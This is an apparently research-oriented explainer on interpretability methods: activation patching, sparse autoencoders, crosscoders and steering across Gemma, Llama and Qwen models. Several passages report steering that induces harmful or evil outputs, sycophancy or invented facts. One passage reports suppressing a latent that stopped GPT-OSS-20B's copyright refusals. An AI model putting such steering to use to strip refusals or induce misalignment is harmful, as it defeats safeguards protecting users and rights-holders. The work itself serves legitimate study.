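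Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They trained one direction in the hidden units of layer 8's feedforward block, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the correct name's lead over the other name, as a share of the original lead.

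| Part patched | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feedforward block, patching the trained direction had a large effect, although patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. No direction there is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect three important attention heads. They also found an effective direction after replacing the feedforward block's weights with random ones, so that direction's effect can't have depended on anything the block had learned.

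### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, that removing the disconnected part can make a faithful direction fail too. In the small network, they split the direction of $h_3$ into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 with the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect.

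However, that figure depends on the length of the connected part. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which amounts to rescaling the part to length 1 and returns the output to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. It also removes the loss for the supposedly illusory direction, because the connected part of any direction here lies along the same line. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the faithful direction from the illusory one in this example, which supports the reply's wider point.

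Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Activations usually vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so they regard such directions as a normal part of how networks represent information. They add that patching in the feedforward blocks changed the answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so one component can matter without changing the answer alone.

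For a modified-only latent, an effect through a dormant pathway is a problem whatever one calls it, because the aim is to learn what the modified model does on ordinary text. Ablation doesn't show whether an effect depends on such a pathway. Removing the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the small network changes its hidden values from $(x,0,x)$ to $(x/2,-x/2,x)$ and its output to 0, as would happen if the direction had carried the number.

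### Comparing the latent with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose patching the whole activation at the same place as a reference, because this copies everything the model computed there and involves no training. Let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $\mathbf{w}$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each direction. For small changes, patching along a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1 has the effect

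$$e(\mathbf{d}) \approx (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta})$$

The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation if the effects of the others add up to a negative number. With $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1,1)$, patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the two vectors has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. With $\mathbf{w} = (0,1)$ instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

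In tests on 14 language models, patching a direction trained to maximise the probability of the desired answer usually had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Training the directions to match the effect of the whole input instead removed most of the excess. In one film-review example on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching a trained direction at one word in layer 10 moved the answer by 86% of the difference between the two inputs, while patching the whole activation moved it by about 10%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared, so the direction had worked mostly by changing where the model attended.

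Sparse dictionaries should be less prone to this problem because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to have a large effect on the output. A decoder direction along which activations never vary would only add reconstruction error. But searching thousands of latents for the largest patching effect brings the problem back. When a latent looks important, it is therefore worth patching the whole activation too. If patching the latent has an effect but patching the whole activation does not, the result is poor evidence that the model normally uses the latent there.

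This comparison checks only the size of the effect. In the small network above, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so it would pass. Measuring how much ordinary activations vary along the patched direction also helps.

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which every earlier component's contribution to a token has to pass through. A new architecture may break that assumption, for example if later layers read directly from an added encoder. The researcher can check this by patching every position of one layer at once. In a standard transformer this gives $R = 1$ exactly. A different value in the modified model means information also travels by another route.

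### How much an edit could achieve

A latent that restores 30% of the difference may be the best edit available, or the dictionary may have captured the property badly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference for this by computing directions from known labels. They again used GPT-2 small and sentences with two names. For each name, and for the order of the names, they averaged the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. If $\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}}$ and $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ are two of these vectors, changing John to Mary means

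$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$$

An edit counted as accurate if it led to the same next token as patching in the true activation from a prompt with the other name. For sparse dictionaries, each edit could remove or add at most two latents, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the true one.

They also measured how much of the activation an edit removed. A dictionary could in principle have one latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping a single latent would then replace nearly everything, and the edit would be accurate without separating one property from another. They gave each latent the weight

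$$\frac{f_i\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{b})}{\|\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\mathbf{b}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction and $\mathbf{b}$ its bias. The weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the removed latents measures the size of the edit.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders did much worse than the supervised directions, even when trained on the same kind of sentences. Two newer designs, gated and TopK autoencoders, were competitive. Ordinary autoencoders trained on general text did even worse, as did dictionaries with frozen random directions. These results come from one model and one narrow task. But most researchers comparing architectures train their dictionaries on general text, so the results are a reason not to immediately attribute a weak result to the latent.

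The same reference works for a modified-only latent if the researcher can label the property. In the plural-subject example, suppose the latent restores 30% of the difference, a supervised edit restores 60%, and the whole activation at the subject restores 75%. The latent then restores half as much as a simple linear edit can. If the supervised edit also restored only 30%, a better dictionary might not help much.

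### A hybrid of two Gemma models

Minder and colleagues used patching between models to test whether the latents they had classified as chat-specific affect behaviour. They took the activation of the base version of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat version:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{hybrid}} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{chat}}$$

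They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and those of the real chat model. A lower divergence meant that the added latents had supplied more of the difference between the models. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. The early-token results cover the second to tenth tokens of each response, where the KL divergence was more than three times as large as over full responses.

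The hybrid with no latents added is the baseline for all the comparisons. Replacing all the latents' contributions reduced the KL divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% on the early tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The paper describes this full replacement as the chat reconstruction plus the base model's reconstruction error, but the printed formula doesn't remove the base model's own contributions, as that description requires. This makes no difference for latents whose base vector is zero.

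One test of the latent ranking split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. On the early tokens, the higher-scoring half reduced the KL divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other, or even did worse. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the higher-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

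Minder and colleagues also tested what the crosscoder had missed by combining the base reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error, so the only chat information came from the error. Over full responses, this reduced the KL divergence slightly more than replacing all the latents did. The missing part clearly contains a lot of information about chat behaviour, but the two reductions can't be separate shares of the difference because they add up to more than 100%. On the early tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the latents.

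The experiment is good evidence that the ranking identifies useful groups, but it didn't test single latents or match the two halves for size and frequency. Position may explain part of the result. About 40% of the chat-only latents were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Copying the chat model's whole activation only at those markers worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

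### Patching between different architectures

The hybrid works because the base and chat models share a coordinate system. If a standard and a modified model have different widths, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{std}} + \sum f_j\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{mod}}$ is undefined because the vectors have different dimensions. If the widths match, the sum exists, but the modified model's later layers would receive an activation in coordinates they can't use, so almost any information from the modified model might seem to help.

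A stitching map could translate the standard activation first. The researcher trains this affine map, $\mathbf{m} = A\mathbf{h}^{\text{std}} + \mathbf{c}$, on ordinary text to predict the modified model's activation $\mathbf{h}^{\text{mod}}$ for the same token. Chen and colleagues have run one model's later layers on another's translated activations, but using such a hybrid to test latents found only in the modified model is still only a proposal.

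Adding each latent's full contribution to $\mathbf{m}$ would be a mistake, because the map may already supply some of it. If $\mathbf{m}$ contained 40% of the contribution, the sum would contain 140%. It is better to use a sparse autoencoder trained only on the modified model and replace the latent's strength, as in patching between prompts:

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{m} + \sum_{j \in S}\left(f_j(\mathbf{h}^{\text{mod}}) - f_j(\mathbf{m})\right)\mathbf{d}_j$$

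The researcher then runs the modified model's later layers on $\mathbf{h}_S$ and measures the KL divergence from the modified model's normal predictions. In the baselines below, hats again mark the autoencoder's reconstructions, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ marks its errors.

| Baseline | Activation used | Remaining KL divergence reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped standard activation alone | $\mathbf{m}$ | Information missing from the standard model or lost by the map |
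| All latents | $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{mod}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\mathbf{m}}$ | Information that the autoencoder's latents fail to restore |
| Error only | $\hat{\mathbf{m}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{mod}}$ | Information that the autoencoder's error fails to restore |

The main danger is that errors in the map can look like new computation. Suppose both models represent whether a text is in French, but the map translates this feature badly. Patching in the modified model's French latent would improve the hybrid's predictions, even though the standard model already had the information. Maps trained by least squares also shrink whatever they predict poorly. If the standard activation explains half the variance along a direction, the standard deviation of the mapped values is only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%, of the real one, and a weak signal may no longer activate its latent.

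Patching shared latents, those with clear counterparts in the standard model, can show how much of an improvement comes from correcting errors in the map. If the map were perfect, these latents would already have the right strengths and patching them would change nothing. Suppose the mapped activation alone gives a KL divergence of 0.80 nats. Patching 200 modified-only latents lowers it to 0.40, while patching 200 shared latents lowers it to 0.45. Then 0.35 nats of the 0.40-nat improvement are not evidence of new computation, and only 0.05 nats remain to be explained.

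A nonlinear map would make fewer errors than an affine map, but it could hide a real difference between the models by computing a feature from the standard model's activations that the standard model itself never computes. An affine map is safer, and the researcher can train it from several layers of the standard model in case the information appears earlier or later there.

A low KL divergence is easier to interpret than a high one. If the mapped standard activation alone nearly reproduces the modified model's predictions on tokens where a latent is active, the standard model already has most of the information needed for those predictions. The latent is then unlikely to represent information that only the modified model has. A high divergence could come from the architecture, the map or ordinary differences between training runs.

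## What does steering with the latent show?

Unlike patching, steering doesn't take the latent's strength from another run, so the researcher can add any multiple of its direction on any text. Jiralerspong and Bricken add the same vector at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, s_{\max}\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the greatest strength the latent reached in the training data, so $\alpha = 1$ adds the latent at that strength. Even $\alpha = 1$ puts the model in an unusual state, because a sparse latent rarely reaches its maximum on one token, let alone on every token.

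Steering tests whether pushing activations along a direction is enough to change the output, not whether the model uses that direction in ordinary operation. In the small network from the previous section, for example, adding 1 to the dormant value $h_2$ raises the output by 2, even though the network never uses $h_2$. If a modified-only latent steers well but ablating it changes nothing, we can safely conclude only that later layers can respond to its direction.

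Steering may also have a different effect from the one the latent's label suggests, because the label describes the text on which the latent is active, while steering shows how later layers respond to it. For example, the Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is active on text about human rights, dissent and the persecution of activists, but adding it leads Qwen to defend the Chinese government rather than write about persecution.

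### Dose-response curves

Testing a single strength can mislead, because the effect of steering often rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove this for a simplified model in which steering changes every logit in proportion to $\alpha$. If the logit of token $k$ changes by $\alpha g_k$, its probability $p_k$ follows

$$\frac{d \ln p_k}{d\alpha} = g_k - \sum_j p_j\, g_j$$

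A token gains probability as long as its $g_k$ is above the current average. Stronger steering moves probability to tokens with higher $g_k$, which raises the average until it exceeds every value except the highest.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, with $g$ values of 0, 1 and 2. The second token's probability rises from 9% to 32% at $\alpha = 2.25$, then falls to 6% at $\alpha = 5$. A researcher who tested only $\alpha = 5$ would conclude that steering suppresses the token.

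In the simplified model, tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than those inside it, so there is a range of strengths at which steering favours the concept. The peak also depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The proof assumes that each concept has a separate set of tokens, which is unrealistic, but tests on eleven language models supported the predictions.

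*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar curve for personality traits and other behaviours. As steering strength rose from 1 to 20, the trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and relevant throughout. Results should therefore include the whole curve, with the latent's natural range marked on it, because an effect that appears only at five times the natural maximum is weak evidence about ordinary text.

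### Coherence, reversed steering and unrelated prompts

Strong steering can make an effect seem to disappear by making the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts and counted answers that were both harmful and coherent. All 313 answers passed the coherence check at $\alpha = 1$, but only 63 passed at $\alpha = 3$ and 4 at $\alpha = 5$. With so few coherent answers left, a low count at $\alpha = 5$ would not show that steering no longer pushed the model towards harm.

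The latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken tested differed in how steering them affected coherence. Qwen's answers stayed coherent across the tested range for the CCP latent. Steering a ChatGPT identity latent in GPT-OSS-20B made the model mention ChatGPT reliably only after coherence had dropped. Suppressing the copyright latent stopped GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, but coherence fell sharply and the model mostly invented the requested lyrics and passages. That latent therefore controls refusal rather than the ability to recall the text.

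Reversing the vector helps separate its effect from general damage. If $e(\alpha)$ is the effect at strength $\alpha$, then $(e(\alpha) - e(-\alpha))/2$ is the part that depends on the sign of the push, and $(e(\alpha) + e(-\alpha))/2$ is the part that does not. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The vector changed the score by 4.23 and its exact negative changed it by −3.90, so the two parts are 4.07 and 0.17. General damage can't explain that result, but random directions can pass this test too, because a small push in almost any direction has roughly the opposite effect when reversed.

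A latent's strength is never negative, so negative steering is realistic only up to a point. On a token where the latent has strength $f$, subtracting $f\mathbf{d}$ ablates it, and subtracting more produces a state that the latent could never produce itself. When asked about democracy in Hong Kong, Qwen normally gave the official Chinese position. At $\alpha = -0.5$, it also mentioned pressure on the press and restrictions on election candidates. On tokens where the latent is at half its maximum, this steering is exactly an ablation, so the result is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses the latent than positive steering can give. However, the steering also changed tokens where the latent was inactive.

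Unrelated prompts can show whether the latent's meaning is narrower or broader than its label. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered a Llama latent for American exceptionalism while asking the model to describe China, India and Italy, and each time it praised the United States instead. When they steered Qwen's CCP latent on prompts about controversies in other countries, Qwen wrote about the Communist Party. These latents therefore don't stand for national pride or propaganda in general. But the American examples used 4 to 10 times the latent's natural maximum, and some of the text was very repetitive.

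### Controls that resemble the tested direction

Luo and colleagues built an anti-sycophancy vector by averaging the differences between activations on paired examples. They compared it with three kinds of control direction, 320 of each. The first kind was uniformly random, and the second was random within the eight dimensions along which activations varied most. The third used the same pairs but flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging. All the directions disturbed predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

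| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with the vector | 95th percentile of effect | Controls with a larger effect than the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the main dimensions | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The vector's effect was 4.23, which would look much more exceptional against uniformly random directions than against the other controls. But a quarter of the random-sign controls had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the vector, and the four with larger effects than the vector all had cosines above 0.80. Their effects were large because they were nearly copies of it. Other latents from the same dictionary can also overlap with a modified-only latent, so results should include the cosine between each control and the latent.

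On at least seven of the 128 test items, the vector also moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, which the average effect does not show.

Luo and colleagues also ran their procedure on continuing English text in French, a task where steering should work. The steering vector passed all the tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Such a positive control is necessary because a latent's failure means little if no direction could pass the tests.

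### A crosscoder with dedicated latents

The main published steering tests across architectures use a design that Jiralerspong and Bricken call a dedicated feature crosscoder. It divides the latents into three sets before training: $I_A$ for model A, $I_B$ for model B and $I_S$ for both. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

$$\|\mathbf{a}^A - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^A_{I_A \cup I_S}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{a}^B - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^B_{I_B \cup I_S}\|^2$$

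where the subscripts show which latents may contribute to each reconstruction. A latent in $I_A$ can neither read model B's activations nor help to rebuild them. Its strength therefore contains no direct information from model B, although all latents still compete for the limited number of active places. Dedicated latents also avoid the pressure that favours shared latents in an ordinary crosscoder.

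The design does not guarantee that a dedicated latent represents an exclusive feature, because latent decoupling can still split a shared feature between $I_A$ and $I_B$.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this trade-off on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concept vectors through a random affine map. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.8.

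Averaged over five seeds, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. The advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably true for real models. The new design also generally had a higher rate of false positives, which included shared concepts in an exclusive set and latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where a missed feature matters more than a false alarm. It is a worse tradeoff for claiming that a particular latent is exclusive.

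Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 131,072 latents and reserving 5% of them for each model. Many of the exclusive latents flagged as potentially important had near-duplicates among the other model's exclusive latents. Both models had supposedly exclusive latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both refused prompts on these subjects in similar ways. They treat the duplicates as possible false positives, but also suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

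### Moving a persona vector from Llama to Qwen

Before interpreting the exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the shared ones corresponded across the two models. They started with steering vectors that made Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and had found these vectors without using the crosscoder. For each vector $\mathbf{v}^A$, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions had the highest cosine $w_i$ with it, and averaged the same latents' Qwen directions:

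$$\mathbf{v}^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They then rescaled $\mathbf{v}^B$ to the length of $\mathbf{v}^A$. The translated vectors had similar effects in Qwen, which flattered the user, made manipulative remarks or invented Nobel Prize winners, depending on the vector.

This is good evidence that the crosscoder aligned at least some features, since the two models share neither weights nor coordinates. But the evidence consists of example conversations, with no comparison against steering with ten randomly chosen shared latents. The latents for the evil vector included ones for torture, manipulation and fraud, so almost any combination of them might make a model sound evil. The hallucination result is harder to explain that way, because its latents mostly concerned formal writing, corporate language and lists.

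### The exclusivity score

If a feature exists only in one model, steering the other model with a translated version of it should not produce the same behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken turned this idea into a score. They used a stitching map to translate a latent's direction, so that the test would not depend on the crosscoder's own alignment. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation, using three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and whole-number strengths from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the two changes in behaviour were, from 1 to 5, and the score is

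$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}$$

The judge had instructions to ignore loss of coherence and differences in the steering strength at which a behaviour appeared. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of its ratings by hand.

They sampled 500 latents from each category and scored those that were active, had a clear label and clearly steered their own model. Scores for the dedicated latents were concentrated at 5. An ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive latents split into two groups, one with high scores and the other with many 1s. The shared latents of the two crosscoders had nearly identical score distributions. The dedicated design therefore seems to select latents that transfer less well.

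But a latent may fail to transfer because the map translated it badly. One latent with the maximum score made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Other latents with that score were about hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and dowries. Both models almost certainly have some representation of these subjects, so a poor translation is a more likely explanation than a missing concept.

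One possible cause is the map's offset. If the map is $W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}$, adding $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation changes the result by

$$\left(W(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{b}\right) - \left(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\right) = W\mathbf{d}$$

so the correct translation of a direction is $W\mathbf{d}$. The paper's appendix gives it as $W\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{b}$, which would add the same vector to every translated latent. If $\mathbf{b}$ were large, it could overwhelm the latent's own direction. Qwen also fell into repetition about "the user" in published examples for other latents, as a common offset might cause, but Qwen may simply respond to any strong push that way.

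Even with the correct formula, the map may be inaccurate for rare features, because they contribute little to the average error that training reduces. It would therefore help to also steer the second model with another translation of the latent, the free vector $\mathbf{v}$ from the section on dictionary artifacts, which is fitted to the latent's own active tokens.

Shared latents provide the positive control. Suppose 70% of exclusive latents get the maximum score, but so do 40% of shared latents matched for frequency and strength. If the map fails equally often for shared features in both groups, and truly exclusive latents always get the maximum score, the share $t$ of exclusive latents that really are exclusive satisfies

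$$0.70 = t + (1-t)\times 0.40$$

which gives $t = 0.50$. If 70% of shared latents also got the maximum score, the test would provide no evidence of exclusivity at all.

If only latents that steer well are scored, the result describes only those latents. For example, if 100 of 500 sampled latents steer clearly and 60 of those get the maximum score, that is 60% of the latents scored but 12% of the sample. The filter is also one-sided, because it requires a clear effect in the first model but not in the second. Suppose every feature were shared and the map were perfect, but each feature had an independent 50% chance of clearly steering each model. Half of the latents that passed the filter would still fail in the second model. To measure this bias, the researcher can also select shared latents that clearly steer the second model and translate them back to the first.

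A successful transfer shows that the second model's later layers can respond to the direction, but not that the model ever produces that direction on its own.

### Two political latents

The strongest evidence from the comparison of Llama and Qwen comes from steering with the latents for American exceptionalism and CCP alignment. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested each latent on 30 prompts at a range of strengths and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for ideology and coherence. Positive steering with the American latent made Llama increasingly assert American superiority while its answers stayed coherent. Steering with the CCP latent moved Qwen towards or away from the Chinese government's position, depending on the sign. Each latent had almost no effect in the other model, and both got the maximum exclusivity score.

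The flat results in the other model are less informative than they look. The crosscoder gives an exclusive latent no direction in that model, so any test has to use a translated one, and a bad translation could also produce a flat line. In the American test, Qwen stayed at 20%, the lowest possible score (a rating of 1 converted to a percentage), so negative steering could not have lowered it. It would also help to know how much the translated vectors changed the other model's predictions in general. If the predictions hardly changed, the steering may have been too weak.

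These latents are also exceptions, since most exclusive latents capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates for further tests. Of the 6,553 latents reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and had a clear label. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, but nearly all concerned general safety topics.

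The Falun Gong latent had a clear label but no consistent effect when steered. The same was true of latents for the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen, and for Native American history and conservative attacks on opponents in Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such latents may be details or correlates of broader features that do affect behaviour.

Some of the latents also appeared in only some training runs. The paper gives two figures for the American latent. It appeared in two of the three runs that reserved 5% of latents for each model, and in four of five runs when one run at 1% and one at 3% are included.

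| Latent | Runs at 5% | All dedicated runs |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending abroad | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The matches across runs are loose. In one run, the description of the CCP latent covers authoritarian governments in general. A researcher who relies on counts of these matches should repeat the steering tests in each run, because latents with similar descriptions may have different effects.

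### How the choice of strength changes the result

To compare two steering vectors, researchers must decide what makes them equally strong. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that this decision can change the result even within one model and one dictionary. They patched small groups of latents between sentences that called for "is" and sentences that called for "are". They computed the latents' strengths first with the dictionary's own encoder, and then by solving for the non-negative strengths that best rebuilt the activation. They then rescaled the patch from the second method to match the first, either in length or in the KL divergence it caused on the same prompt.

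On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's patch made the model prefer the other answer 175 times. When the two patches had equal lengths, the alternative patch failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one where the encoder's patch had not. The average gap between their effects was 0.181 logits. When the patches had equal KL divergence, they gave the same result on all 304 inputs, and the average gap was 0.021 logits.

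Part of that advantage is built into the method. If only the two answers had any probability, the KL divergence would depend only on the difference between their logits before and after the patch. Matching the KL divergence would then nearly force the effects to match. When Zhang and colleagues excluded the two answer tokens from the calculation, the gap on the Llama inputs rose slightly to 0.029 logits, and two of the 175 switches disappeared.

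On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the patch's length separately at each token left a gap of 0.012 logits, smaller than the gap from matching KL divergence (0.047) or total length (0.085). The two patches pointed in nearly the same direction on these inputs but distributed their length differently over the tokens. The sample is small, and the result has no confidence interval.

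Some patches could not reach the required KL divergence within the allowed range of strengths. In the hardest setting, which used alternative strengths constructed to differ from the encoder's, only 16 of 40 inputs matched. A wider search recovered some of the failures, and these generally had larger gaps than the original matches. Dropping unmatched inputs can therefore make two interventions look more similar than they are.

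### Equal strength in two models

Zhang and colleagues compared interventions within one model. The problem is worse between two models, because their activations may differ in scale and their later layers in sensitivity. Using the same multiple of $\mathbf{d}$, or even vectors of the same length, does not make the pushes equally strong. The best available approach is to adapt the method of Luo and colleagues and match the KL divergence on neutral prompts that play no part in the behavioural test. For a small push $c\mathbf{v}$, the average divergence is

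$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,\mathbf{v}^\top F\,\mathbf{v}$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. Each model has its own $F$, so each needs its own $c$.

Suppose the modified model reaches a KL divergence of 0.10 nats at $c = 4$, while the translated vector needs $c = 11$ to reach the same divergence in the standard model. At $c = 4$, the standard model's divergence would be about $0.10 \times (4/11)^2 = 0.013$ nats. Using the same coefficient in both models could therefore make the latent look exclusive to the modified model only because the standard model was steered much more weakly.

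The researcher should use the same neutral prompts, token positions and output length for both models, and choose each coefficient before looking at the behavioural scores. Matching at several levels, such as 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30 nats, gives two curves to compare instead of two points. The formula holds only for small pushes, so the researcher should search for the coefficients directly at each level. If a vector cannot reach a level without leaving its natural range or making the text incoherent, the results should report this.

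Even at equal KL divergence, a model that is more certain of its predictions may respond differently to the same disturbance, so shared latents and random directions should be put through the same procedure in both models. If shared latents steer both models equally well at 0.10 nats and the modified-only latent steers only the modified model, unequal steering strength is unlikely to explain the difference. If the shared latents also fail to steer the standard model, the translation or the test is probably at fault.

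## Does the architectural change produce the latent?

A latent can affect the modified model's behaviour even if the modification did not produce it. The two models usually start from different random weights, and one may learn a feature that the other does not for that reason alone. To trace a latent to the modification, the researcher has to intervene on the changed component and measure the effect on the latent.

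### Disabling the changed component

The upstream test compares the latent's strength in two runs of the modified model on the same text, one normal and one with the changed component disabled. Over the tokens $t$ on which the latent is normally active, the share of its activity that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{off}})}{\sum_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{on}})}$$

A value near 0 means the latent depends on the component, and a value near 1 means it does not. The component has to come before the dictionary's layer, or it cannot affect the latent. The strengths should again come from a sparse autoencoder trained only on the modified model, because the standard model's unchanged activations could keep a crosscoder latent active.

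How to disable a component depends on the architecture.

| Changed component | Intervention | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Fix it at its mean, or use its values from other tokens | The mean may be a value the gate never takes |
| Expert routing | Shuffle the router's choices between tokens | Experts receive tokens unlike those they trained on |
| Extra loop | Skip it | Later layers receive an unfinished state |
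| Differential attention | Set $\lambda$ to 0 | The total attention weight rises from $1-\lambda$ to 1 |
| Added memory or encoder | Replace its output with the output for another input | The replacement may share content with the original |

Differential attention computes two attention patterns and subtracts a learned multiple of the second from the first, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_1 - \lambda\boldsymbol{\alpha}_2$ (*Differential Mamba*, 2025). A normalisation step after the subtraction reduces the side effect listed in the table.

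The value used to replace a gate matters a great deal. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), gates on the attention output reduced its average size from 0.71 to 0.05. Setting those gates to 1 would make the output about 14 times too large, which could change almost any latent. Replacing each gate with its average value keeps the scale about right and removes only the gate's response to each token. When the researchers did this, the output was less sparse than with the real gate, so the sparsity came partly from the gate's selectivity and not only from its small values.

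Disabling a component can also increase a latent's activation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed groups of earlier latents in an unmodified architecture and measured the activation of a later one. Removing one group raised the later latent's activation substantially, because that group normally suppresses it. Removing weakly connected latents hardly changed it. A rise in activation is therefore evidence that the component is connected to the latent, but not that it produces the latent.

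### Why disabling a component can mislead

The main difficulty is that the rest of the model adapted to the component during training. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how a gate and the surrounding attention weights adapt to each other when trained together. Disabling the gate then produces activations unlike any in training. A latent may disappear because the activations are abnormal, even if the component doesn't compute it.

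This problem affects studies of Engram, a memory module that looks up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) switched off the module's output in a trained language model. Performance fell to 29–44% of its original level on tests of factual knowledge but stayed at 81–93% on reading comprehension. The paper warns that this mismatch with training may add noise to the results, so it concentrates on these two kinds of task, where the contrast is clearest.

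*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) shows how misleading such a test can be. Closing the memory pathway of a trained image-generation model raised its FID, an error score for generated images, to 115. But a model trained from scratch with fixed random numbers in its memory scored 2.53, almost as good as the 2.43 of a model with learned memory. The 115 comes from a smaller sample of images, but that can't explain such a large gap. The trained model relied on the pathway, but what the memory had learned made little difference to image quality.

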